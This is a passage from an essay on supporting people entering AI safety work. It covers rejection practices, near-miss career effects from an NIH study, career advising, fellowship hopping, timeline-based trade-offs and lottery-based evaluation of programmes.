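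Some organisations do more for the applicants they reject. ML4Good, which runs introductory programmes, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It puts applicants who narrowly miss out on a waiting list and encourages overqualified ones to apply as teachers. MARS, a mentored research programme, writes to rejected applicants again about a month later. Horizon, which helps people into policy work in Washington, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop there with all expenses paid. It also gives them $400 of credit for having applications reviewed and adds their names to talent lists.

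Near misses can have lasting effects on a career. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 561 who narrowly won one. Before the decision, the two groups were alike in publications, citations and experience. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

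A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Among those who stayed, however, 16.1% of the near-miss scientists' papers in the first five years were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

Failure may have taught the near misses something or made them try harder. Or perhaps the weaker ones had left, which would raise the average of those who stayed even if nobody improved. To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until the same share of each group remained. This made the remaining winners look better, but the near misses still outperformed them. The departure of weaker scientists is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evidence isn't overwhelming, though,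 because the estimates designed to isolate the effect of a near miss have p-values of 0.041 and 0.046.

Near misses who stayed had a higher rate of highly cited papers, but this only roughly makes up for the people who left, so it doesn't show that rejection is good for a field. Suppose, with an invented starting figure, that 80 of 100 winners stay and that everyone who stays publishes ten papers. If 13.3% of the winners' papers are highly cited, they produce about 106 such papers. About 67 of 100 near misses would then stay, and at their rate of 16.1% they would produce about 108. Wang and colleagues also warn against deliberately putting obstacles in young scientists' way.

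The scientists who disappeared from the NIH system didn't necessarily stop doing useful work. Some may have joined companies or found other funders. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people with doctorates who leave science are especially likely to work for large employers that pay well.

The results only partly apply to AI safety. Someone who applies for a major NIH grant has usually spent years building a research career, whereas a rejected fellowship applicant may have taken one course and have no income. Rejection is probably more likely to make such a person leave and less likely to make them come back stronger. But it does seem that in AI safety, too, one decision near the cut-off can drive away people as good as those accepted. The study didn't test whether a kind rejection letter would have kept people from leaving.

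Contact can also give applicants false hope. If a programme tells 300 people that they nearly got in, some will spend another year on applications that were never going to succeed. Organisations worry about the work and legal risks of giving individual feedback. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests sending all applicants a description of the common features of strong answers and of weak ones, so that they can judge their own.

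People also need support after they enter the field. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that someone who leaves after six months, or spends those months unhappy under a bad manager, still counts as a success in the conversion statistics. Calling people three months into the job might reveal such a problem early enough that a change of manager could solve it.

### Advice that changes with events

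One-to-one advice helps people who have several plausible options and can't tell which to try first. Advisers at 80,000 Hours compare options with people, introduce them to others and sometimes help them find jobs or funding. Advice from a single conversation soon goes out of date, though. In 2023 an adviser could sensibly have told a student to aim for a junior technical post, but by late 2025 several organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff.

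An adviser can prepare for such changes by agreeing with the person on when to review the plan. Ana might decide to apply for four security posts and take on one evening project. If she has no interview by March, she and her adviser will find out why before she applies anywhere else. If an interviewer says her skills are fine but she doesn't understand how researchers use AI models, she can spend April learning that without changing the rest of the plan.

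The closest trials of this kind of advice come from outside AI safety. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to help animals, tested one-hour calls similar to those at 80,000 Hours and a nine-week online course in separate randomized trials. It took the results as tentative evidence that both had helped, but warned in its report that problems with the method rule out firm conclusions. The trials also tested advice given over a short period, not a plan that someone kept revising for years.

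Advisers may recommend what they know best. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in other fellowships. An adviser who suggests a research fellowship to everyone sends them all to the most crowded option. Advisers can also change their advice too often. Someone who changes direction with every new AI model will keep starting over in new fields and never stay in one long enough to become good at it.

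### Who can afford an irregular path

Suppose two equally good candidates each have a 10% chance a month of finding an AI safety job once they start looking full time. One has savings for three months and the other for a year. The first has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of finding a job before the money runs out, and the second has a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance. An employer who looked only at the people hired might conclude that the field attracts persistent people, when some of them had more savings.

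Besides money, visas and family obligations can constrain people. In many countries, a work visa ties its holder to one employer, so resigning to explore other work could mean having to leave the country. A parent may be unable to spend three months in Berkeley or London, even if the programme pays for the flight and a room. Programmes usually describe these as logistical problems and seldom address them in rejection letters.

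The available programmes are harder for people who already have jobs. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that part-time programmes are unpaid, while the competitive full-time ones pay. Ana can keep her salary and do unpaid work in the evenings, or resign for a stipend that lasts a few months. A paid part-time programme would help her, as would a full-time one that let her spread the work over a year.

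Paying everyone a stipend of £3,000 a month for six months while they look for work would cost £18,000 per person. A funder could spend less by promising to pay it only to people who seriously try to enter the field and can't find a job afterwards. If one in four claimed the full amount, the average cost would be £4,500 per person. The promise would reassure people like Ana, who have skills that other employers want and so may never need to claim. It would do little for somebody who has no money to live on during the attempt, and some people might look less hard for work if they knew the payments were coming.

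Neither scheme solves the visa problem. An organisation can solve it only by sponsoring people, hiring them in the country where they live, or offering work they can legally do without leaving their current employer. Remote work makes all of this easier, but people who work remotely get fewer of the meetings that seemed to help at Harvard.

### From one fellowship to the next

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 139 of the 647 people it traced (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 11% had done another after a programme meant to lead directly to a job. The share was 20.2% at ERA, a research fellowship, and 6.9% at MATS. The share who eventually do another could be higher, because some of the 647 were still in their first programme.

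Field-builders call this fellowship hopping, and often treat it as a fault in the fellow. One commenter instead compares it to students doing several internships before graduating. The comparison is fair when the second programme teaches something different, such as a policy fellowship for someone who has only done technical research. It is less convincing when someone does a third similar project because she can't find a job, or because a fellowship is the only way to get paid for research. Another commenter wonders how many people return mainly for the money and would do better with a grant.

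Giving places to returning fellows also leaves fewer for newcomers. The same discussion includes an estimate that about 10% of each MATS cohort has done MATS before, which is 12 places in a cohort of 120. If those fellows would have continued equally well with a grant and an occasional talk with a mentor, their places could have gone to 12 people who had never done MATS.

A ban on second fellowships would hurt people who have good reasons to do one. A programme could instead ask returning applicants what they would learn this time and which jobs they had applied for. Someone who applied for ten research jobs and got no interviews probably needs something other than another research fellowship, while a few months' income might be enough for someone who reached four final interviews.

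### If time is short

All of this support assumes that people have time to explore, but *Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues that they may not. If AI will soon transform the world, someone who keeps applying and getting better at it is practising how to look competent when she could be doing something useful now. A stronger objection is that AI systems may soon do much of the research that newcomers are training for.

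Current forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ widely. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) sets itself a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AI meeting it arrives this century. These dates refer to different things, and a company's target isn't a neutral forecast, but they range from about 1.5 to 24 years away.

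Suppose, using invented figures, that someone who starts work today produces 10 units of value a year until AI takes over her work. If she explores for a year first, she finds work that suits her better and then produces 13 units a year. If she explores for only a month, she then produces 11 units a year.

| Years until AI takes over the work | Start now | Explore for a month | Explore for a year |
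|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 15.6 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| 24 | 240 | 263 | 299 |

A year of exploration is worthwhile only if she has more than about four years and four months left, so it is a bad choice if only 18 months remain. A month of exploration makes up for the lost time in 11 months. Short timelines are therefore a good argument against long exploration but a weak one against a short trial, provided the trial leads to better work. If work done before powerful AI arrives matters much more than later work, she should give extra weight to the top row.

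Studies of different kinds of support also cover different lengths of time. The Harvard pairs applied together within weeks of meeting. Ginther and colleagues measured the effects of mentoring after 4 to 14 years, and Wang and colleagues followed scientists for 10 years. Those two studies can't show that support is worth paying for if the work has to be finished by 2028.

One reply to the objection is that adaptable people become more valuable when needs change quickly. 80,000 Hours says field-building develops social and entrepreneurial skills that are hard to automate, and expects AI progress to make these skills more valuable. If AI takes over routine experiments, organisations may still need people to persuade governments, manage teams and protect computers. Ana could then be useful even if many junior researchers were not.

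But an irregular career isn't proof of adaptability. Someone may have changed fields four times because she learns quickly, or because she did badly in each. The studies of scientists who changed topic suggest that most people lose something when they move. The reply works best for people whose existing skills will still be scarce. It is a weaker reason to collect a little experience of everything.

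The advice to stop applying and start working is also harder to follow for people without savings. Someone who needs a salary has to apply for something, however short the timeline, while a person with a year's savings can begin a project right away.

### Finding out whether support works

The fairest test is a lottery among applicants who are nearly equal. A programme with 60 places could accept its 40 best applicants, then fill the last 20 places by lot from the next 40. The 20 who lose the draw are a good comparison for the 20 who win. The programme would have turned away 20 of those 40 anyway, so the lottery changes which of them get help without reducing the number.

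Lotteries are less attractive when places aren't scarce. Animal Advocacy Careers put half the applicants for one service into a control group and said it wouldn't do so again. An organisation with room for everyone could still randomise the timing of its help, for example by offering half the applicants advice now and the other half advice in six months, though that can show only short-term effects.

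Some people who lose the lottery will apply again and get in. In the CeMENT trial, 42 of the 163 women in the control group reapplied, and 28 of them eventually attended. Leaving out those 28 would have biased the comparison, because the women who reapplied were probably more determined. Ginther and colleagues therefore compared the women by their original assignment. If everyone in the treatment group attended and 17% of the control group did so later, a difference of 9.1 points between the groups implies that attending had an effect of roughly 9.1 / 0.83 = 11 points.

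A programme that doesn't want to run a lottery can compare people just above and just below its cut-off, as Wang and colleagues did. This works only if the programme scores everyone before it decides and mostly sticks to the scores. It also requires a lot of applicants. Wang and colleagues used 16 years of NIH applications and found fewer than 1,200 people close enough to the cut-off.

AI safety programmes are small, so they would have to pool their results. If about 40% of applicants end up in the field, a trial with 100 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. With 500 in each group, it can detect differences of about 9 points. The smaller trial would require five lotteries of 40 people each, and the larger one would require 25.

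Evaluators should also ask whether the control group lost jobs to the people who got help. Suppose there are 20 jobs, and without the programme each group would have filled 10 of them. If the programme helps its participants win 15, the control group gets 5. The groups then differ by 10 jobs, although the programme hasn't added any. Evaluators can check for this by asking employers whether the jobs would otherwise have stayed unfilled.

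Follow-up should last several years, because a person's first job is a poor guide to what they will be doing in the fifth year. It should cover everyone who entered the lottery, including those who lost and those who now work in other fields. Ginther and colleagues searched university websites and LinkedIn, then asked former colleagues about anyone they still couldn't find. They lost track of only seven women, whom they counted as not on the tenure track. By contrast, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimates that its LinkedIn profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni.

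The label "left the field" gives too little information about people who work elsewhere. A former fellow who drafts AI rules for a regulator, one who speeds up AI development at a company and one who teaches chemistry would all get the same label. Programmes could send a yearly form asking people for their employer and main task, whether they use anything they learned, and whether they would consider returning. Programmes should ask permission to send it when people first apply, because applicants have little reason to agree after they have been rejected.
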